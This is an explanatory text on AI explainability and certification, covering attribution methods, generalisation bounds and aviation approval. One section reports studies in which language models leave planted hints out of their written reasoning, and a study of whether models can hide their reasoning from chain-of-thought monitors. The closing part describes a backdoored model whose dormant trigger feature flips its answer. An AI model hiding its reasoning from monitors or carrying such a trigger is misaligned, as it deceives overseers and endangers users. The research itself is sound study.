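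Both answers follow from the formula. The independent version is faithful to what the model computes, while the other also reflects how the features are related in the training data. Judging whether a Shapley value is faithful therefore requires knowing its baseline and its rule for unknown features. Calculating the value exactly also takes a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the best-known family of tools for calculating Shapley values, usually relies on approximations.

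Other attribution methods use different calculations. A gradient shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, often a black image, to the actual one. An occlusion map records how far the model's confidence drops as a blank rectangle moves across the image. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) tries many variations of the input and fits a small linear model to the outputs.

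A local approximation like LIME's is faithful if it predicts the model's outputs throughout the region it is meant to cover. Cima and colleagues describe a trade-off between the accuracy of the approximation, the size of the region and the simplicity of the explanation. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. *Explaining Explanations in AI* concludes that most methods then available were reliable locally at best and misleading about the model as a whole.

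### Features that are sufficient for the output

A formal explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's output. For a model f and an input x, a set of features S is sufficient if f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted input x′ that agrees with x on S. Researchers usually look for a minimal set, from which no feature can be removed without losing this guarantee.

Suppose the model in the table labels a photograph "cow" when the score is above 0.35. For the cow on grass, the shape alone is sufficient, because a cow shape scores 0.4 on sand and 1.0 on grass. The grass alone is not sufficient, because a camel on grass scores 0.3. Changing the background therefore can't change this label, even though the Shapley values of 0.5 for the shape and 0.4 for the grass made the two features look almost equally important.

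If the threshold is 0.5 instead, the cow on grass needs both features. A camel on sand then has two minimal explanations, the camel shape and the sand, because either is enough to keep the score below 0.5. A complete answer would list both explanations.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva set out a general procedure in their 2019 paper *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. At each step, an automated solver checks whether the output could change. If it could, the procedure fixes that feature again; otherwise it stays free. The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set.

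The proof makes the explanation faithful over the whole set of permitted inputs. For photographs, however, that set may include arrangements of pixels that no camera would produce, and ruling them out could require fixing so many pixels that the explanation is useless to a person. Restricting the proof to realistic photographs would help, but it would require a precise definition of "realistic". The proof also becomes difficult to compute with a solver when the network is large.

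### Accounts of internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal parts to recover the algorithm it runs. For an animal classifier, they might propose that one group of units detects grass and another combines the result with the animal's shape. This account is faithful if the parts do what it describes, which they can test by changing those parts. If switching off the supposed grass detector doesn't change how the network classifies photographs with swapped backgrounds, the account is wrong or incomplete.

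Pictures of what a unit responds to are weaker evidence. Cima and colleagues describe a method that starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Different settings can give very different images for the same unit, and published papers tend to show the ones easiest to interpret. Cima and colleagues regard such pictures as sanity checks that may reveal a fault but can't establish correct behaviour.

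### Randomisation checks

For several years, researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading that could be in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that stays the same after this can't be showing what the network learned. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map is the same for both networks, it can't be showing how the images relate to their labels.

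Simple gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model.

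The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, so a person might have accepted them. But the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as randomisation began.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight check also depends on the images. It used composite images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the check, because its map for a random network was clearly different. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still be useful on others.

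Passing both checks proves little by itself. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as its seed, would pass because its map would change whenever the weights did, but the map would explain nothing. The checks are still used as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight check to a new image model designed to show the contribution of each patch of an image, and the maps changed substantially, as the check requires.

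### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a person can infer from an attribution about how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

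The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with a range of piecewise linear behaviours outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

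A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 0.6 for an applicant's income of £40,000 and 0.2 for the baseline income of zero. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.4. The score might rise with income around £40,000, or it might fall there after an earlier peak. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether earning slightly more would raise the score.

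The proof generalises this construction. For any behaviour near x and any attribution, it builds a model that has both, by bending the function elsewhere until the baseline average comes out right. Suppose somebody uses attributions to decide between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the first, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising the second. The theorem states that

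specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so the two can't add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

This is a worst-case result about all the models in the class, and training might produce only the well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore retrained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tests. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

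The image experiments treated single pixels as features, but most users care about larger regions, so the results don't show that a map can never draw attention to the right part of an image. They do undermine a common inference in applied work. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. In general, a zero attribution doesn't imply that a feature has no effect.

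Attributions are still accurate in some settings. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times on altered inputs. The lender could enter an income of £42,000 and check the model's output.

### Retraining the same network

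Explanations may also change when developers retrain a network without changing its design or data. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) varied the random seed, the order of the training examples and the dropout rate (the share of units randomly disabled during training). They then trained a simple classifier to identify which of two networks an explanation came from. The consistency score is 100% if the classifier can only guess and zero if it is always right.

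Networks that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays had a consistency of 33% with SHAP, which corresponds to a classifier that identifies the right network about 83% of the time. With Integrated Gradients, the consistency was 17%. The networks were about equally accurate, at roughly 76%. On handwritten digits, support vector machines, an older kind of model, had a consistency of 94%, compared with between 0 and 7% for individual neural networks.

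Watson and colleagues conclude that the networks really had learned different features, since standard measures of explanation quality did not account for the inconsistency. The support vector machine's training problem has a well-defined optimum, which gives it the algorithmic transparency that Lipton found missing in deep networks. However, a low consistency score does not show how much the explanations differ in practice, because a classifier with access to thousands of pixel scores can pick up a tiny systematic difference that no doctor would care about.

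Faithful explanations should differ when the models do, so an approver who accepts an explanation as evidence would need a new one after every retraining, even if accuracy stayed the same. Vinuesa and colleagues call for measures of stability as well as faithfulness, and warn that describing a network as "attending" or "reasoning" can obscure what it computes.

### The stated reasoning of language models

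Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can look like an explanation of the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether such reasoning reflects how the models reach their answers. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models shifted towards A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern.

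*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, were longer on average than the faithful ones.

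In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models both whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very unfaithful in the test with planted hints but almost perfectly faithful in this one, because the two tests measure different failures.

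*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a more favourable result. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. But when a task is too hard to solve without written intermediate steps, the text is part of the computation, and the models had difficulty hiding what they were doing without substantial help.

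This suggests a test of faithfulness like the one for internal mechanisms. If changing a step in the written reasoning changes the answer accordingly, that step helped produce the answer. But the reasoning may still omit other influences. All these results come from models released by 2025, and the percentages may not hold for later ones.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of black box models are unreliable. For decisions about matters such as parole, credit and medical treatment, she therefore recommends that developers build models from the start that people can follow.

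The argument starts from the premise that people must be able to check individual high-stakes decisions. Rudin cites a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was denied parole after an error in calculating his COMPAS score, a commercial estimate of the risk of reoffending. He could have found and proved the mistake if the formula had been simple and public.

One reply is that accuracy may matter more than being able to check a model's decisions. Lipton warns that insisting on models doctors can understand might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. Doctors also prescribe drugs that trials show to work, even if their mechanisms are poorly understood. But a trial is evidence that a drug works for patients like those in the trial, and it does not help someone whose record contains a typing error.

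Rudin's next premise is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original model. If it is wrong for 10% of inputs, people can't rely on it for any particular decision, because they don't know which 10%.

Rudin's premise holds for a simple model that imitates a complex one, but not for an explanation that answers a narrower question. A formal explanation can prove, without reproducing the rest of the model, that the cow's shape determined the label of one photograph. The premise therefore rules out fewer explanations than it first appears to, although the approximate methods it does affect are the most widely used.

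A further premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Rudin's example is a list of three rules, using only age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She expects such cases because, when many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that a simple one is among them.

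The evidence for this is weaker for images and sound. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these still use deep layers to make the comparison. Cima and colleagues leave out models that are interpretable by design because they assume that such models could not perform well enough for their aviation applications. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with deep networks, and this engineering makes the inputs hard to understand. Equal accuracy on a test set also does not mean equal accuracy on other data, even for rules as simple as the shape rule and the background rule.

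Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that people who can see how a model works will use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a model with two features and visible weights were better at predicting its outputs, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

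Rudin's practical proposal withstands most of these objections because it would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone selling a black box to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. For parole scores, that comparison is easy to make, and the simple model may well do at least as well. For a network that finds runways in camera images, a developer might have no interpretable model good enough to compare, and the approver would still have to decide how much weight to give the available explanations.

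## Statistical guarantees on familiar data

An approver can count a network's mistakes on test data even without being able to find out which rule it learned. If the test inputs are independent draws from the training distribution P and had no influence on the fitting, the count gives a statistical upper bound on the true error rate L(f, P). This holds for any model.

### From a test score to a bound

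Suppose a model has a true error rate p and gets a share p̂ of n test inputs wrong. The approver's worry is a lucky test, in which p̂ comes out well below p. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

P(p̂ ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To see why, let Xᵢ be 1 if the model gets input i wrong and 0 otherwise. For any positive number s, the test is lucky by at least t exactly when exp(s Σ(p − Xᵢ)) is at least exp(snt). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a threshold is at most its mean divided by the threshold. Because the Xᵢ are independent, the mean is a product of n factors, one per input, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability of a lucky test is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt). This bound is smallest when s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

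Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(1/0.05)/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. A model that mislabels 2% of 10,000 test images therefore has a true error rate below about 3.2%, unless the test set is among the one in twenty for which the bound fails. Halving the margin requires four times as many tests.

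Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for the worst case, a rate near one half, where chance has the most effect. For accurate models, an exact calculation gives a lower limit. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define this limit as the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n tests is at least δ, and note that no tighter bound is possible. For 200 errors in 10,000 tests, the limit is just under 2.3%. The same calculation gave the 2.7% limit for the cow-and-camel classifier, which was tested on only 2,000 images. Hoeffding's formula would have given 4.7%.

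Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, but a large file of test data may contain few independent tests. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 10,000 frames in less than six minutes. If all the frames show one approach to one runway, they are closer to a single test than to 10,000.

Choosing between models on the test set also weakens the bound, because the best score may belong to the luckiest model. To correct for this, the developer replaces δ with δ/K, where K is the number of models, because the chance that at least one of them gets a lucky score is at most K times the chance for one model. For 100 models and 10,000 tests, the margin rises only from 1.2 to 1.9 points, because K appears inside a logarithm.

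An average error rate can hide a fault concentrated in one group. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort small photographs into animals and objects, after changing the label of 30% of the cats to "object". Only 3% of all the training labels were wrong. The network then misclassified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set and handled the other animals almost normally, although the labels did not distinguish cats from other animals. A separate error bound for cats would have exposed the fault, but a bound for each group requires enough test examples from that group. With 1,000 cats, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 percentage points.

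### Tests without a failure

Safety engineers often want to know what they can conclude from a perfect record. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this equals 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), so np is about ln 20, and

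p ≤ 3/n approximately.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A network with no errors on 10,000 independent images has an error rate below about 0.03%, a much tighter bound than the 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

If failures occur at a constant rate over time, the same rule applies to hours. Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours then requires the three billion failure-free hours mentioned earlier. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A simulator can accumulate hours faster than an aircraft, but the bound then applies only to simulated flight.

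### Bounds from the training data

A low error rate on the training examples is poor evidence of how the model will do on new ones, because training chose the model for doing well on those examples. The correction for choosing between K models deals with this problem, provided K counts every model that training could have produced. If C bits are enough to specify any of these models, K is at most 2 to the power C, and ln K is at most C ln 2.

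Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, state a more flexible version. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives every possible model h a probability π(h), with a total of at most 1. The permitted chance of error, δ, is then shared out among the models in proportion to π(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

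where L(h) is the true error rate and L̂(h) the rate on the n training examples. If π puts all its weight on one model, ln(1/π(h)) is zero and Hoeffding's bound returns. If the analyst has a code that describes h in C(h) bits, a natural choice is π(h) = 2^(−C(h)), and the numerator becomes C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ). This is the description-length bound, or Occam bound, after the principle that simpler hypotheses are preferable.

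A network with a million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers has a description 32 million bits long. Suppose it is trained on 60,000 examples, the number in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Multiplying the description length by ln 2 gives about 22.2 million, and dividing by 120,000, twice the number of examples, gives 185. The square root is 13.6, so the bound puts the true error rate at most 1,360 percentage points above the training error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls a bound vacuous when its limit is trivial, such as an error above 100%, so this bound is vacuous.

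For a network that can be described in 10,000 bits, the same calculation gives √(6,934/120,000), or 0.24. If the network makes no training errors, its true error rate is then below 24%. A gap of five points would require a description of about 430 bits. At about 173,000 bits, or just under three bits per training example, the gap reaches 100 points and the bound becomes useless.

The code must be chosen before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise the analyst could assign the one-bit code "0" to whichever network training produced and claim an excellent bound.

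### Short descriptions and readable ones

The bound fits the idea that a model generalises when it has learned a pattern instead of storing the answers. Writing down 60,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 199,000 bits. A 10,000-bit model that gets nearly all of 60,000 training labels right must therefore use some regularity in the data, and a regularity that holds across 60,000 random draws from P will probably hold for the next ones.

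A model with a long description may still generalise well, but this bound can't guarantee it. A short rule may also be the wrong one, even if it generalises perfectly to new photographs from the original source, as "grass means cow" does.

A short description may also be impossible for a person to understand. Lotfi and colleagues get short descriptions by starting from random weights and letting training move them only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. The trained network is then the starting point plus a random matrix multiplied by a short list of coordinates, which they round and compress. Each coordinate changes weights throughout the network, so someone could read the whole list without learning what rule the network follows.

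Bazinet and colleagues go further in one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first train a network on half of the training data, then describe an adjustment to it in about 0.03 kilobytes, or 240 bits. The adjustment improved the network little, if at all. The description is short because it omits the millions of weights from the first stage, which is valid if the analyst computes the bound on the other half of the data.

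Readable rules benefit from the bound when they are short. A list of rules that fits into 100 bits would have a gap of about 2.5 points with 60,000 examples. Prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, are an intermediate case. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* derives useful bounds for prompts optimised on a small set of examples by using more informative priors ("prior" is the usual name for π).

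Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If every prompt has the same prior probability, the gap with 1,000 examples is 33 points. If the prior gives natural wording enough extra probability that each token adds only 3 to ln(1/π) instead of 10.8, the gap falls to 18 points. The prompt is a short, readable description, but it explains little because the language model that acts on it is as opaque as before.

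### Random labels and uniform convergence

The older theory of generalisation measured how many different labellings a type of model could produce, and held that more flexible models were more likely to generalise poorly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) why this theory could not explain generalisation in neural networks. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them. The networks reached zero training error, but their test error was about 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

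With the correct labels, the same networks generalise well. A bound that depends only on the design of the network and the number of examples must cover both cases, so it has to allow a gap of 90 points. Lotfi and colleagues say that networks' ability to fit random labels made the early bounds vacuous. The description-length bound avoids the problem because it depends on the particular network that training produces, and a network that has memorised random labels has no short description.

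Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised a deeper objection in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*. Most bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that the gap between training error and true error is small for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some cases such bounds cannot explain generalisation, even when the set contains only the models that training produces.

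Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a useful signal in a few features and only noise in many others. Training picks up the signal, but it also adds a trace of each example's noise to the weights. On new inputs these traces nearly cancel out, so the classifier is accurate. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a sample that is just as probable as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. Any bound that has to hold for all typical samples and all the models trained on them must therefore allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between training and test accuracy, even though the classifier generalises well.

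This doesn't rule out every useful bound. The proof concerns particular learning problems, and it doesn't affect held-out tests, because each one evaluates a single fixed model. But the result helps explain why much of the later work proves its guarantee for a compressed or randomised version of a network, or uses extra data.

### PAC-Bayes and the first useful bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomised model. Instead of one setting of the weights, the analyst has a probability distribution Q over settings and draws a new one for each prediction. Bazinet and colleagues give the standard theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

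average L(h) ≤ average L̂(h) + √( (KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both averages are over models h drawn from Q. KL(Q‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/π(h)) and measures how far training has moved Q from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one model from a countable list, the divergence becomes ln(1/π(h)), as in the description-length bound. Spreading Q out makes the divergence smaller. A network that works equally well when its weights vary slightly doesn't need 32 bits to specify each one.

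Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first widely noticed success in 2017, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Their bound on MNIST was about 17%, for a randomised network with a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reduced the bound to about 2.3%, for a network with a test error of 1.4%. Photographs were harder, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) gave a bound of about 58% for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using a prior chosen independently of the data.

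These guarantees cover the noisy or compressed network, not the original, and the two can perform very differently. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of random noise to the weights of an ordinary image network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%.

### Language models

Bounds are harder to obtain for text because the tokens in a document depend on each other, so they aren't independent examples, and because the usual loss has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent units and mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which caps the loss. Together with their compression method, this gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language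 Models* (2024) reports that these bounds held only for versions of GPT-2 so heavily compressed that they produced ungrammatical text. That paper uses individual tokens instead of documents and gives bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level approach. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits to store each parameter, it estimates the gap at about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2. A nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms.

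A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing between about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing between about 45. Guessing at random from the whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous, though far from the measured performance. Finzi and colleagues show that the bound tightens as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights degrades larger models less.

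The quantity in this bound measures how well the model would predict if each next token in the training text were drawn again with its context held fixed. It doesn't cover new documents, and a low next-token loss doesn't establish that a model's medical advice is correct.

### The best results of 2026

Bazinet and colleagues certify the original network using a simpler model. They prove an upper bound on the simpler model's error rate, then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled inputs. The network's error rate can't exceed the simpler model's error rate plus their disagreement rate. Unlabelled inputs are cheaper to collect than labelled ones, and the method doesn't restrict how the network was built.

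Göring and colleagues train a copy of the network on four-fifths of the data and record the values in its last hidden layer for every image. They then give each held-out image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in that layer. The final network can be wrong only if the neighbours' vote is wrong, the vote differs from the copy's answer, or the copy's answer differs from the final network's. For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, these happened on 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2% of images. Allowing for sampling error brings the total to 12.4%.

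The main results on images, with those of Göring and colleagues at 95% confidence and those of Bazinet and colleagues at 99%, are as follows:

| Source | Data | Test error | Bound | Model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST | 2.5% | 17% | Randomised network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | 1.4% | 2.3% | Randomised network |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Original network |
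| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Original network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% | Original network |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 20.9% | 23.1% | Nearest-neighbour vote on a pretrained network's features |

The tightest of the 2026 results depend on held-out data. In Bazinet and colleagues' experiments, the best stand-in was a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Göring and colleagues also test their nearest-neighbour votes on images kept out of training. An approver who has such data might as well use the ordinary test. An error rate of 4.3% on the 10,000 standard CIFAR-10 test images gives a limit of about 4.7% at 95% confidence, which is far below 12.4% and doesn't require training five extra networks. The error and bound match closely for ImageNet because that calculation is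 itself a held-out test of a fixed classifier.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports that bounds which track ranges of possible values through each layer still weaken as networks get deeper.

The more elaborate bounds are more useful for studying why a network generalises. To test whether the arrangement of images in the hidden layers matters, Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart. On photographs of house numbers, the networks still learned the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell towards chance. Because the experiment changed the arrangement directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. Good performance seems to need images of the same class to be close together, but the experiment doesn't identify the cues that put them there. A network could, for example, group images of cows by the grass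 in the background.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's guidance asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds, and the agency commissioned the MLEAP project to find out whether this was possible. The testing laboratory LNE and the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis carried out the work between 2022 and 2024. They selected 17 bounds and computed them for small public datasets and for three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions (the ACAS Xu system).

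In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. The slides from EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) add that the tight results came from small networks with a lot of data, and that applying the bounds naively doesn't guarantee generalisation. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some bounds based on the size of the weights get worse as real performance improves. They recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

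The aviation tasks had more basic problems too. The damage detector was meant to reach 95% accuracy but managed 41% on lightning strikes and 62% on dents, mainly because there were too few pictures. Airbus's speech model did very well on Airbus recordings, mostly from a few French airports, but poorly on public recordings from elsewhere in Europe. A tight bound based on the Airbus recordings would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the model did poorly on recordings from other airports.

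Bounds also depend on the data being a fair sample of the intended use, and MLEAP looked for ways to check this. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tried could isolate even some of these factors, and all of them "remain fuzzy" and need expert analysis. Some methods worked on tables and images but gave no useful results on speech. An applicant can therefore calculate a margin to a tenth of a percentage point but still has to rely on expert judgement that the data is a fair sample.

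Results from 2026, after the project ended, considerably improve the bounds for deep networks. They don't help with completeness, because they also assume that the data are drawn independently from the right source.

### Being right every time

Galibert and colleagues also ask how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed when a model is 95% accurate. A language model may also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill.

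Each of 18 models answered every question six times. For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, for example, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the consistency score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one. Multiplying these scores across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

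| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | All 16 answers in a family | 16 answers if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column raises the single-answer rate to the sixteenth power. The models did much better than those figures because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four answers right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%. Its answers to a given question were therefore nearly always all right or all wrong, so asking it again would seldom reveal a mistake. Weaker models were less consistent, and across all 18 models about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly only sometimes.

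Small changes to a question mattered more than its general type. In most of the four-question families where a leading model made mistakes, it failed only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Testing only the original question would have missed the fault. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason longer before answering helped much less with pictures than with text and arithmetic.

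These percentages are not estimates of how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. The exam therefore concentrates on weak spots, although 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were finished. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested their consistency across variants.

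Each model gave 3,264 answers on the exam, but answers within a family are related, so counting each one as a separate test would overstate the evidence. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families. The margin for GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is 4.3 points. A developer who wanted a certificate of consistency for a particular use would have to draw the questions from that use and count each family as one test. If a model answered every question correctly on every attempt in 300 such families, the rule of three would put the share of families with a failure below about 1%, for the same number of variants and attempts.

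## Why tests on familiar data do not settle behaviour elsewhere

A held-out test can put a tight limit on L(f, P), but an approver usually also wants to know L(f, Q), the error rate where the model will work. A short argument shows why the test can't supply that figure by itself:

1. A behavioural certificate depends only on the model's outputs for inputs sampled from P, and on the correct labels for those inputs.
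2. Two models can agree on every input that P can produce and disagree on others, as the shape rule and the background rule do.
3. Both models therefore get the same certificate, which can't show which of them the developer has.

A huge number of models can share a certificate. Suppose a model takes ten yes-or-no features and gives a yes-or-no answer, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. If one feature is always "no" under P, at most 512 of those inputs can appear in a test. Even a test that covers all 512 leaves 2⁵¹² (a 155-digit number) possible ways to answer the other 512.

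This argument does not contradict the statistical bounds, which apply only to P. To draw conclusions about Q, the approver needs something more, such as test inputs from outside P, evidence about how the model computes its outputs, or a reason to think that training would not have produced the bad candidate.

### A feature that stays at zero during testing

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn the argument into a theorem. They define a prediction-side certificate as any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution under P of the input X, the correct label Y and f(X). Examples are accuracy, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and conformal coverage (how often the set of candidate labels output by a conformal method contains the correct one).

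The proof relies on a "dormant" feature v, which is zero for every input that P can produce. For example, a runway finder might receive a signal from an ice sensor that never registered ice on any test flight. A reliable model f ignores v. A compromised model f′ computes the same score s(x) and then adds a multiple of v:

s′(x) = s(x) + W·v.

Since v = 0 throughout the test, the two models give identical scores and every prediction-side certificate is the same for both. When the sensor detects ice in flight and v becomes 1, the score of f′ changes by W, which can reverse its answer.

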